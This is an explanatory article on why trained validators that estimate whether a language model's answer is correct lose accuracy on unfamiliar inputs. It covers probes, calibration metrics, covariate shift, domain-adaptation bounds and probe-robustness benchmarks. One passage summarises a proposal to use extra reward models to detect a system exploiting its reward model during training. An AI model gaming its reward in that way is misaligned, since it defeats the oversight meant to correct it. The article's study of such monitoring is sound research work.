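# Why external uncertainty estimators fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether shared training data helps them

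## What a validator is and how its confidence is measured

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Uncertainty quantification, a branch of machine learning, gives each answer an uncertainty score so that a program can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. One tool for this is a validator, a trained system outside the model's normal output that estimates the chance that the model's answer is correct. Validators often work well on inputs like those they learned from and worse on others. Researchers still disagree about how much worse they perform and whether the right training data can prevent it.

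### A quiz with a second scorer

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the example of a trivia question, "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", to which a language model might reply "Olympia" or "Corinth". A second system takes in the question and the reply and returns a number, say 0.90. Someone then checks the reply against the answer key. After a few thousand questions, the record of which ones the model got right can be used to train a better scorer.

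Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, built such records on a large scale. They put questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to models of between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The models answered freely, and a judge model with access to the reference answers marked each response. Each entry holds a question, a response and a right-or-wrong label. These entries are the validator's error data, and training one validator used about 10,000 of them.

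A validator estimates P(correct | question, answer), the share of similar cases in which the model is right. Training moves its output, v, towards this probability by applying a penalty of −log v when the answer was right and −log(1 − v) when it was wrong. For a wrong answer, a score of 0.99 gets a penalty of 4.6, while a score of 0.60 gets only 0.9. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when v equals the true share of right answers among the cases that the validator cannot distinguish. Xiao and colleagues also trained a version that isn't given the answer. It estimates P(correct | question), so it can predict, before the model replies, whether the model will get the question right.

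### Four ways to build one

In practice, the choice of method depends mostly on how much access you have to the model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into white-box ones, which need the model's token probabilities, its internal layers or the model itself, and black-box ones, which need only the text it produces.

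A probe is a white-box validator, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an output. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists designs that use different activations: P(IK) uses those for the question alone, SAPLMA uses those from the layers that best capture correctness, and InternalInspector uses those from every layer. Probes take few resources to train. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of them for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, normally on 1,800 examples each. But only someone who can run the model and read its layers can use a probe, which rules out most models that companies sell as an online service.

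A separately trained error predictor doesn't need that access, only the model's text. It learns from past questions, answers and marks. *Beyond the high score* (2025) calls such a system an "assessor" and builds assessors for entries to Melting Pot, a contest for AI agents that act in groups. If people already know which features of a task predict failure, an ordinary statistical method such as logistic regression is enough. Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned a whole language model, Qwen3-8B, on the error data.

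Another language model can also do the scoring, without any error data. It can act as a judge, which reads the question and answer and writes a verdict, or as a surrogate, whose own confidence is used in place of the judged model's. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a surrogate for agents whose internals are closed, and checks their actions with the surrogate's log-probabilities instead of a written verdict. The surrogate therefore has to expose its token probabilities.

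A calibrator converts an existing score into a probability. Vashurin and colleagues fit theirs on a held-out set of answers with known raw scores and quality ratings. Their simplest version sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the average quality in its bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes related methods. Isotonic calibration learns the edges of the bins from the data and never maps a higher score to a lower probability, while temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities. A calibrator needs only scores and quality ratings, though the method that produced the scores may need much more.

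All of these compete with a score that requires no training. Maximum sequence probability is the probability that the model gives its own answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, gives a score of 0.68. Stacey and colleagues found this method the most competitive of the untrained ones they tried. It is the natural baseline for a probe, since a validator that cannot beat it adds nothing. Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. The confidence it states is often poorly calibrated, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes often do better.

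### Uncertain, wrong and unfamiliar

Much confusion about validators comes from failing to distinguish between how uncertain the model is, how likely its answer is to be right, and how far the input is from earlier inputs.

Uncertainty in the strict sense is defined for a question alone. Lin and colleagues write it as U(x), which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible answers. The usual formula is the entropy −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x), summed over answers s. Confidence, C(x, s), is defined for a question and one particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the capital of France as an example. Uncertainty depends on the probabilities of Paris, Lyon, Toulouse and all the other answers, whereas confidence can be just the probability of "Paris".

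Neither uncertainty nor confidence is the same as correctness. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is a defensible answer, yet a model that splits its probability between them is highly uncertain.

Still, a model's own uncertainty is a good clue to its errors. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) ran DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average entropy was 0.844 when the model was right and 1.567 when it was wrong. But uncertainty doesn't reveal confident mistakes, which a validator can help catch. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) put misleading context in front of questions that a model had previously answered correctly, and some of the answers turned wrong while the uncertainty stayed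 low. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by the model's own measure and found that disagreement with other models exposed wrong answers among them.

An input is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the validator's error data, and out of distribution, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one. If the error data consists of trivia questions, new questions from the same collection are in distribution. Questions from a science exam are out of distribution but fairly near, and requests to summarise a news article are far. Stacey and colleagues ordered five training conditions by their distance from the test data, starting with the test's own dataset, then mixtures of other datasets, then a single dataset of the same kind of task, and finally a single dataset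 from a different task. They concede that several things change at once between conditions, since a new task usually brings new subject matter, a different difficulty and longer or shorter answers.

An unfamiliar input need not produce an error. A model may answer a geography question correctly even when it is written in capitals, in verse or in Portuguese. It can also fail on an ordinary trivia question because its training text repeats a popular mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncertainty can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity in image classifiers. Photographs of several objects get high uncertainty because more than one label fits, even though they come from the classifier's own distribution. Images that belong to none of the known classes often get low uncertainty. When thresholds on the standard uncertainty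 scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Uncertainty estimators may fail on unfamiliar inputs because a classifier learns only the distinctions its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped inside the network, and a detector based on distance from the training images did barely better than chance. Uncertainty can also fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when they look less alike. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Some malformed digits had high uncertainty, while some clothes had very low uncertainty.

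Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a different task from predicting errors. A perfect validator would flag the popular mistake and accept the answer to the Portuguese question, the opposite of what a perfect detector would do. Li and colleagues add that in many applications people want a model to cope with mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, so merely flagging the change is of little help. Their evidence concerns detectors, though, and does not show how well a validator predicts errors on the same images.

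### Three bodies of data

"Similar data" can refer to any of three collections. The model's training data is whatever the model learned from before the quiz. If the validator is also a language model, the validator's pretraining data is the large, general body of text it first learned from. The error data is the set of marked answers described above.

Not every validator has all of these kinds of data. A surrogate has pretraining data but no error data. A calibrator has no pretraining data, and its error data is only a list of scores and marks. A probe also has no pretraining data, but it depends indirectly on the model's training data, which shaped the activations it takes as input. A fine-tuned language model has both pretraining data and error data, and the two may differ widely. An input can also be in distribution for the validator but not for the model. For example, a quiz about this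 year's elections may match the error data exactly even though the model's training text stops a year earlier.

The shared-data condition is the unproven hypothesis that a validator is reliable only where it has learned from data similar to the model's. Its meaning depends on which data is meant. A related informal idea appears in a 2023 LessWrong post, *validator models a simple approach to detecting goodharting*. The post concerns reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour during training and which the system can learn to exploit. It proposes detecting this exploitation with additional reward models, called "validators", that learn from the same human judgements but start from different random settings or have a different architecture. The validators should agree on ordinary cases and disagree on strange ones. The post relies on shared data for the agreement, but it also warns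 that validators too closely correlated with the original reward model would have the same flaws, and it recommends diverse datasets as a remedy. That recommendation is in tension with the shared-data condition, at least in its simplest reading.

### Ranking and calibration on ten answers

Testing any such claim requires measuring how good a validator is at two separate things, ranking and calibration. A validator ranks well if it gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a calibrated system that assesses retinal scans. Of the scans to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease, eight in ten do show disease.

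In this invented example, a validator has scored ten quiz answers, six of which are correct. The last column gives a second set of scores for the same answers.

| Answer | Result | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 6 | right | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 7 | right | 0.88 | 0.45 |
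| 8 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in all but two of them, which pair answer 5 with answers 6 and 7. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92, which is very good.

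Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy. To compute it, we group answers with similar scores, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If we split the ten answers into the five with the highest scores and the five with the lowest, the top group has an average raw score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.17. The bottom group has an average raw score of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.46. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.315. Someone who treated these scores as probabilities of being correct and accepted every answer above 0.80 would accept all ten, including the four wrong ones.

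The rescaled scores keep the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.92. The group averages are now 0.80 and 0.40, which match the accuracies exactly, so the ECE is zero. This overstates how well calibrated the scores are, because they were chosen to fit these ten answers. The ECE also depends on the grouping. If the answers are split into five pairs instead of two groups of five, the ECE of the same scores is 0.17. Xiao and colleagues report a second calibration measure alongside ECE because of this instability. A validator can also be calibrated without being able to rank answers. If it gave every answer 0.60, it would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and it would be no use for choosing which answers to check.

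PRR, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how well a score picks out answers to discard. Discard the lowest-scored answer, then the next lowest, and note the accuracy of what remains each time. For the table it goes 0.60, 0.67, 0.75, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and then 1.00 four times, an average of 0.851. Discarding at random leaves the accuracy at 0.60 on average. An oracle that threw out the four wrong answers first would average 0.887. PRR places the score between these two:

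PRR = (0.851 − 0.60) / (0.887 − 0.60) = 0.87

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches chance, and a negative value means that the validator tends to reject the better answers. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries. Its value depends on how many answers are rejected. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that few users would reject more than half of all answers. In this example, stopping after five rejections lowers the PRR to 0.71, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

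Real validators can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues tested validators on Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. To score Llama3.1-8B's answers, they asked a language model whether each one was correct and used the probability of "yes". This gave an AUROC of 0.891 and an ECE of 0.352, close to the values in the invented table. A validator fine-tuned on Llama3.1-8B's past answers had only a slightly better AUROC, 0.901, but its ECE was much lower, at 0.028.

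A calibrator can often close much of such a gap without a new validator. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to outcomes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it cut the ECE of a linear probe from 0.141 to 0.072 and that of a small neural-network probe from 0.125 to 0.039. Platt scaling cannot fix a poor ranking, because its curve always rises and so keeps the answers in the same order. Cruder calibrators can worsen the ranking. Replacing each raw score in the table with its group's accuracy, 0.80 or 0.40, reduces the ECE to zero, but the resulting ties lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.71.

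## Why a rule learned from past errors breaks on new inputs

A validator learns its rule from a record of marked answers, which covers only some questions. Training does not constrain what the validator does with other questions. How well it does on them depends on whether the pattern it learned still holds, and we cannot determine that from the error data alone.

### From marked answers to a rule

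Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, built validators for two language models that write code. Each model wrote candidate programs for a set of programming problems, and the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test. They then showed each program to the model that wrote it, asked whether the program was correct, and saved one layer's activations just before the model replied "Yes" or "No".

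Each program thus became a list of numbers, x, with a label y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. One of their validators is a logistic regression, which turns x into a probability:

V(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x multiplies each number in x by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned constant. Training looks for the weights with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average over the error data of

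−[y log V(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − V(x))]

This is the penalty from the trivia quiz. Its average is lowest when the score v equals p, the true share of right answers, because the slope, −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), is zero only there. With enough examples and a flexible enough formula, V(x) therefore approaches P(correct | x).

Developers usually train several versions, using different layers and stopping points, and keep whichever does best on held-out examples. Those examples normally come from the same source as the training data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split can preserve the same artefact in both parts. If one contributor wrote all the hard questions in a quiz and always ended them with two question marks, the punctuation would predict errors as well in the held-out examples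 as in the training examples.

Cross-entropy is an average that weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the error data. An input that never occurs has no weight, so the validator could give it 0.01 or 0.99 without changing the training loss. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that training neural networks this way generally leaves their uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs uncontrolled unless the developer explicitly trains on such inputs.

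*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a small example in which a learned rule fails completely on new data. Each input has two coordinates, and its label depends only on whether the second is positive. In the training data the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so a rule based on either one can be perfect. In the new data the signs always match, so the rule based on the first coordinate is always wrong. Both rules fit held-out data from the training source equally well, so no amount of it can distinguish them.

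Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how to expose it by training several models that do about equally well on familiar data but differ on unfamiliar data, and concludes that familiar data is not a reliable basis for choosing a model to use elsewhere. The probes of Stacey and colleagues are an example. One-layer and two-layer versions of the same attention-based design both reached a PRR of 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B's short answers when trained on data from the same datasets as the test. When trained on datasets for a different task, the one-layer version scored 0.16 and the two-layer version −0.27.

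### A new mix or a new link

The probability of meeting a certain input and a right answer together is a product of two factors:

P(x, correct) = P(x) × P(correct | x)

Either factor can change. If only P(x) changes, the new field has a different mix of inputs, but each kind of input is as likely as before to get a right answer. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If P(correct | x) changes, the link between features and errors is different, so the link the validator learned no longer holds.

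Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 90% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones are correct. A validator that uses only length learns to score them 0.90 and 0.40. Then users ask for more explanations, and 80% of the answers are long. If the two rates hold, the model's accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, but the validator's scores still match the accuracy of each kind of answer. A validator that has accurately learned P(correct | x) for every kind of input it will receive stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes.

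That is a demanding condition, because validators work from incomplete descriptions of the input. Suppose a validator has no access to length and gives every answer 0.65. If it was perfectly calibrated on the old mix, it is overconfident by 0.15 on the new one. Johansson and colleagues make the general point that the link between a reduced description and the label can change even if the link between the full input and the label stays fixed, and that only a description that loses no information is safe in general. A probe gets the activations of one or a few layers, and an error predictor gets only the text. A shift that changes only the mix of full inputs may therefore change the link between the validator's partial description and the label.

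Which learned links hold on new inputs depends partly on what the validator predicts. The validators of Campos and colleagues transferred better between two programming benchmarks when they predicted whether a program was correct, largely because they detected problems on which the model tended to fail. None transferred reliably when they predicted whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" was right. Stacey and colleagues found signs that, for question answering and summaries, the link between activations and correctness changes between datasets.

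### Reweighting the error data

For a pure change of mix there is a classical remedy, importance weighting. It multiplies each example's loss by how much more common that kind of input is in the new field:

new loss = average over the error data of w(x) × loss(V(x), y), where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The ratio w(x) requires only unmarked inputs from the new field, which are usually easy to collect. In the example, short answers fall from 50% to 20% of the total and get a weight of 0.4, while long answers rise from 50% to 80% and get a weight of 1.6. With these weights, the validator that cannot use length would output (0.4 × 0.90 + 1.6 × 0.40) / 2 = 0.50, which is the correct average for the new mix.

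The formula fails on inputs that have no examples in the error data, such as chemistry questions when the data is a trivia collection with no chemistry in it. If p_old(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and there is no marked answer to multiply by it. Johansson and colleagues call the requirement sufficient support, meaning that every input that can occur in the new field must have at least some minimum density in the old one.

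Thin coverage is nearly as bad. Suppose 1% of 1,800 marked answers are long, while 80% of the answers in the new field are. The 18 long answers get a weight of 80 each and the 1,782 short ones about 0.2, so one wrongly marked long answer counts as much as roughly 400 short ones. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the whole set carries about as much information as 28 equally weighted examples. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the standard guarantees require the average of w(x)² to be finite, and that this condition often fails in practice. The problem tends to grow with the number of features, according to *Stratified Learning* (2021), and a probe's input can have thousands.

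One compromise is to correct partly by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights of 80 and 0.2 become about 8.9 and 0.45. The effective sample size rises from 28 to about 510, but the long answers make up only 17% of the total weight instead of the 80% they should have. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

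The weights are also uncertain. Much of the theory assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Even exact weights may not be worth using. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), unweighted training on the old data sometimes beat weighted training that used the true ratio.

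### A ceiling on the validator's error

Reweighting does not help when the link changes. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general result that covers both kinds of change. It bounds a classifier's error in a new field by its error in the old one plus two measures of how far the fields differ.

A validator becomes a classifier once it accepts or rejects each answer. Let ε be the share of answers on which its decision disagrees with the mark, and let f(x) stand for P(correct | x). Then

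ε_new ≤ ε_old + d₁ + min(average_old |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|, average_new |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|)

The term d₁ measures the change of mix as twice the largest difference between the two fields' probabilities for the same set of inputs. The last term measures the change of link, averaged over whichever field gives the smaller average.

The validator that accepts short answers and rejects long ones misjudges 10% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones in the old field. Half of the answers there are long, so its error is 0.25. When the share of long answers rises to 80%, d₁ is 0.6 and the link term is zero, so the bound on the error is 0.85. The actual error is 0.34, so the bound holds but is far too loose to be of much use here.

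Ben-David and colleagues replace d₁ with a narrower distance that counts only the differences that matter to the type of rule in use. Developers can estimate this distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does badly, that suggests the two are close. This approach adds another term, λ, which is the combined error in both fields of the best single rule of that type. Computing λ requires marked answers from the new field, and a developer who had enough of those could train on them instead.

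These formulas compare the validator's error data with the inputs it will receive. They include neither the model's training data nor the validator's pretraining data, which matters for the shared-data condition. The model's training data affects them only indirectly, by helping to determine which answers are right. If the inputs are similar and the link is unchanged, the bound guarantees that a validator with a low error keeps it, but a large distance doesn't prove that the validator will fail.

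*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studied learners that have marked examples from the old field and only unmarked ones from the new. Even when the link is unchanged, such a learner is guaranteed to succeed only if the inputs are also similar and some single rule works well in both fields. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. Validators may still work in practice, but success on dissimilar inputs must rest on some further fact about the two fields, which the developer has to assume or check.

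### When the pattern reverses

The damage is greatest when the link between answer length and correctness reverses. A long answer may mean that the model is rambling in trivia, but that it has written out its working in arithmetic. Suppose the validator learned from trivia to score short answers 0.90 and long ones 0.40, and is then used in a field where 50% of short answers and 85% of long ones are right. Half the answers are still short and half are long.

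| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Validator's score | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Share right, old field | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Share right, new field | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Gap in the new field | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The ECE in the old field is zero because both scores match the actual accuracy. In the new field it is 0.425, the average of the two gaps between score and accuracy.

The AUROC can be calculated from 100 short and 100 long answers in each field. In the old field, 130 are right and 70 are wrong, which makes 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 90 × 60 = 5,400 of them. In another 3,300, the two answers have the same length and so tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100 = 0.77. In the new field, 135 answers are right and 65 are wrong, which makes 8,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in only 50 × 15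 = 750 of them, and 3,775 are ties, so the AUROC is (750 + 1,887.5) / 8,775 = 0.30. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a program that kept only the high-scoring answers would keep the less accurate half.

Simple monitoring would miss this failure. The mix of short and long answers has not changed, so a detector that looks for unusual lengths would find nothing. The validator's average score is 0.65 in both fields, while the model's accuracy has gone from 65% to 67.5%, so average confidence still matches accuracy almost perfectly. Platt scaling can't repair the validator's ranking of answers.

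The first bound is exact here. The validator's old error (0.25), d₁ (0) and the change of link (0.425) add up to 0.675, which matches its actual error in the new field, the average of 0.50 and 0.85. The second bound is looser. The best single rule for both fields is to accept everything, which is wrong 35% of the time in the old field and 32.5% in the new one, so λ is 0.675 and the bound is 0.925. In both bounds, the whole increase over the old error comes from a term that nobody can compute without marks from the new field.

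### Why unmarked answers are not enough

Unmarked answers accumulate as soon as a system is in use, but they are not enough to estimate the damage without further assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new field requires an assumption that determines how inputs relate to labels there. This holds even for someone who knows the old field completely and knows exactly how common each input is in the new one. The proof covers validators because they are classifiers with the labels "right" and "wrong".

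In the reversal, the unmarked data from the new field is the same as in the old one, half short and half long, so we cannot tell from it whether the validator's AUROC is still 0.77 or has fallen to 0.30.

Reasonable assumptions can also lead to very different estimates. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with label shift, in which right and wrong answers each look the same as before but their proportions have changed. If 80% of the new, unmarked answers are long, the two assumptions give different accuracies for the model in the earlier example. Under covariate shift, short answers are still right 90% of the time and long ones 40%, so accuracy is 50%. Under label shift, 69% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones are still short, as in the old field. For only 20% of all answers to be short, accuracy must have dropped to about 10%. No amount of further unmarked data would show which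 estimate is correct.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new examples below that threshold to estimate the new error rate. Across a range of image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Many real shifts therefore do detectably change a classifier's confidence, and it is still worth looking for such changes despite the impossibility proof. But the method estimates accuracy over a whole dataset, not the chance that one answer is right, and they accept that it must fail on some shifts. It fails on reversal because the scores have the same distribution as before, so any estimate that depends only on them stays at the old value, even though the share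 of the validator's decisions that are right has fallen from 75% to 32.5%.

### High confidence far from the data

A validator built on a standard network has no tendency to drift towards 0.5 on strange inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output either zero or their own input, can become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the training data.

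Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a single linear formula in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the raw class scores change linearly with distance, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The final probabilities depend on those gaps, so the confidence in one class approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, provided that no region's formula treats two classes identically.

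A logistic-regression probe is the simplest case. Suppose its log-odds that an answer is correct are 0.5 times the value of some feature, and that the feature stayed between −2 and 2 in the error data. The scores in that range run from 0.27 to 0.73. Far outside it, at 10, the score is 0.993. At −10 it is 0.007, which is an equally confident prediction that the answer is wrong. Changing an input in a direction that the weights ignore doesn't change the score, so a very strange input can also get exactly the same score as an ordinary one.

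Temperature scaling does not remove the problem. Dividing the log-odds by 2 only moves the point where the score reaches 0.993 from 10 to 20. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network gives these unfamiliar inputs high confidence.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It doesn't apply directly to probes on language models either, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its activations are bounded. The proof therefore shows that the form of the network doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data, but not that a particular probe will be overconfident on unfamiliar text.

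Some designs do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function network bases its scores on how close an input is to stored examples. Far from all of them, every score shrinks towards zero and the classes become equally likely, which for a validator means 0.5. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that Bayesian neural networks offer the same protection. These average over many networks that fit the data, and the theory is that those networks will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In D'Angelo and Henning's thought experiment, there are only two candidate rules, which disagree on every input. A little data from a narrow range is enough to rule one out, and the uncertainty then vanishes for all inputs, including those far outside the range. They also calculated the exact Bayesian answer for infinitely wide networks and found that, with common designs, the uncertainty did not reflect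 where the data lay. They suspect a trade-off between generalising strongly beyond the examples and being uncertain there.

### Learning from errors on fresh data

Measuring disagreement between networks also fails when they all make the same mistake, because they then agree. *DEUP* (2021), short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, instead trains a second predictor on the errors.

The basic procedure trains the main predictor, runs it on examples it did not learn from, and records its loss on each. It then fits an error predictor, e(x), to those losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, e(x) estimates the chance of an error, which is 1 − V(x). An ordinary validator therefore already does most of what DEUP does.

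What DEUP adds is a distinction between error that more learning could remove and error that it could not. It subtracts an estimate a(x) of the irreducible part:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Suppose repeated measurements of a temperature vary around 22 degrees with a variance of 4, and the model predicts 25. Its expected squared error, e(x), is 4 + (25 − 22)² = 13. Subtracting the noise, a(x) = 4, leaves u(x) = 9, the part that better training could eliminate. Developers can estimate a(x) from repeated measurements, or set it to zero if they know the data has no noise. If they can't estimate it, they can still set it to zero as a pessimistic choice, which makes u(x) too high. The subtraction matters a great deal when a system decides where to collect more data, but e(x) is more useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, since the answer is equally wrong whatever the reason.

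An error predictor must be trained on errors from data that the main predictor has not learned from. The main predictor does better on its own training examples, so an error predictor fitted to those would underestimate future errors. When data is scarce, *DEUP* uses a form of cross-validation. It trains the main predictor on all but one part of the data, records the errors on the part left out, and repeats with new splits. Held-out errors are harder to get for validators of language models, because a model's training text may include the quiz questions later used as error data. A validator trained on such a quiz would learn how often the model is right about questions the model was trained on. Sharing data with the model can hurt a validator in this respect, which complicates the shared-data condition.

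The error predictor also needs suitable features. In DEUP's experiments with predictors that keep collecting data and retraining, the input x alone was not enough, so the developers added an estimate of the density of training data around x and a measure of how much the model's predictions vary there. Such features may carry over to new fields better than the details of the input do. For example, a rule that the model does worse where it has had few examples might still help on a chemistry exam, while a rule that it is good at geography would not.

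Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, tested a similar idea on an image classifier. Their validator uses the ten training images whose internal representations are nearest to that of the new image, whether their labels match the classifier's prediction, and the classifier's confidence. They trained it only on errors on familiar images. On the standard ImageNet validation set it predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.844 for the classifier's own confidence. On a newer version of the set, with the same classes but slightly different images, the figures were 0.845 and 0.826, so the validator kept its small advantage under a small change in the inputs. Average distance to the neighbours, used alone, did worse than the classifier's confidence, at 0.772 on the standard set. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many mistakes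 occur close to the training data, where the classifier cannot tell two classes apart.

So DEUP still depends on a stable link between sparse data and errors. Its error predictor can learn from unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, but only if someone has marked answers to them. The errors must also come from the model in use. If a provider replaces the model with a new version, the old record describes the previous version's errors, and the link may have changed even though users are asking the same questions.

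## How much validators lose as inputs change

In theory, a validator's performance on new inputs can hold up, decline or reverse, so the loss has to be measured. Some early groups reported that their probes worked well on new datasets, while others found that theirs rarely beat a score that needs no training. Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift to find out why the results differed, and used it to compare their about 2,000 probes under the same conditions.

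### Five training sets for the same test

They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and six test datasets. Answers average about two words in TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation about a passage). Answers average 37.5 words in PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and in the news-summary collections XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

The table gives the PRR on Llama's short answers under each of the five training conditions, averaged over the three short-answer datasets. The second column lists the data used to train the probes that were tested on TriviaQA.

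| Training data | For a TriviaQA test | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Two-layer attention-based probe | Maximum sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 200 examples from each of nine | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three sets of summaries | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
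| One dataset, different task | Summaries of chats | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe is a small neural network that uses activations from halfway through the model. In distribution, its PRR is 0.06 higher than that of maximum sequence probability. When it is trained on the mixture, which still includes other question-answering datasets, its PRR is 0.11 lower. In the last three settings, it keeps 41% to 56% of its original PRR. The attention-based probe uses token probabilities and the weights that the model gives to recent tokens. It does as well as the middle-layer probe in distribution, but its PRR ends far below chance, at −0.36.

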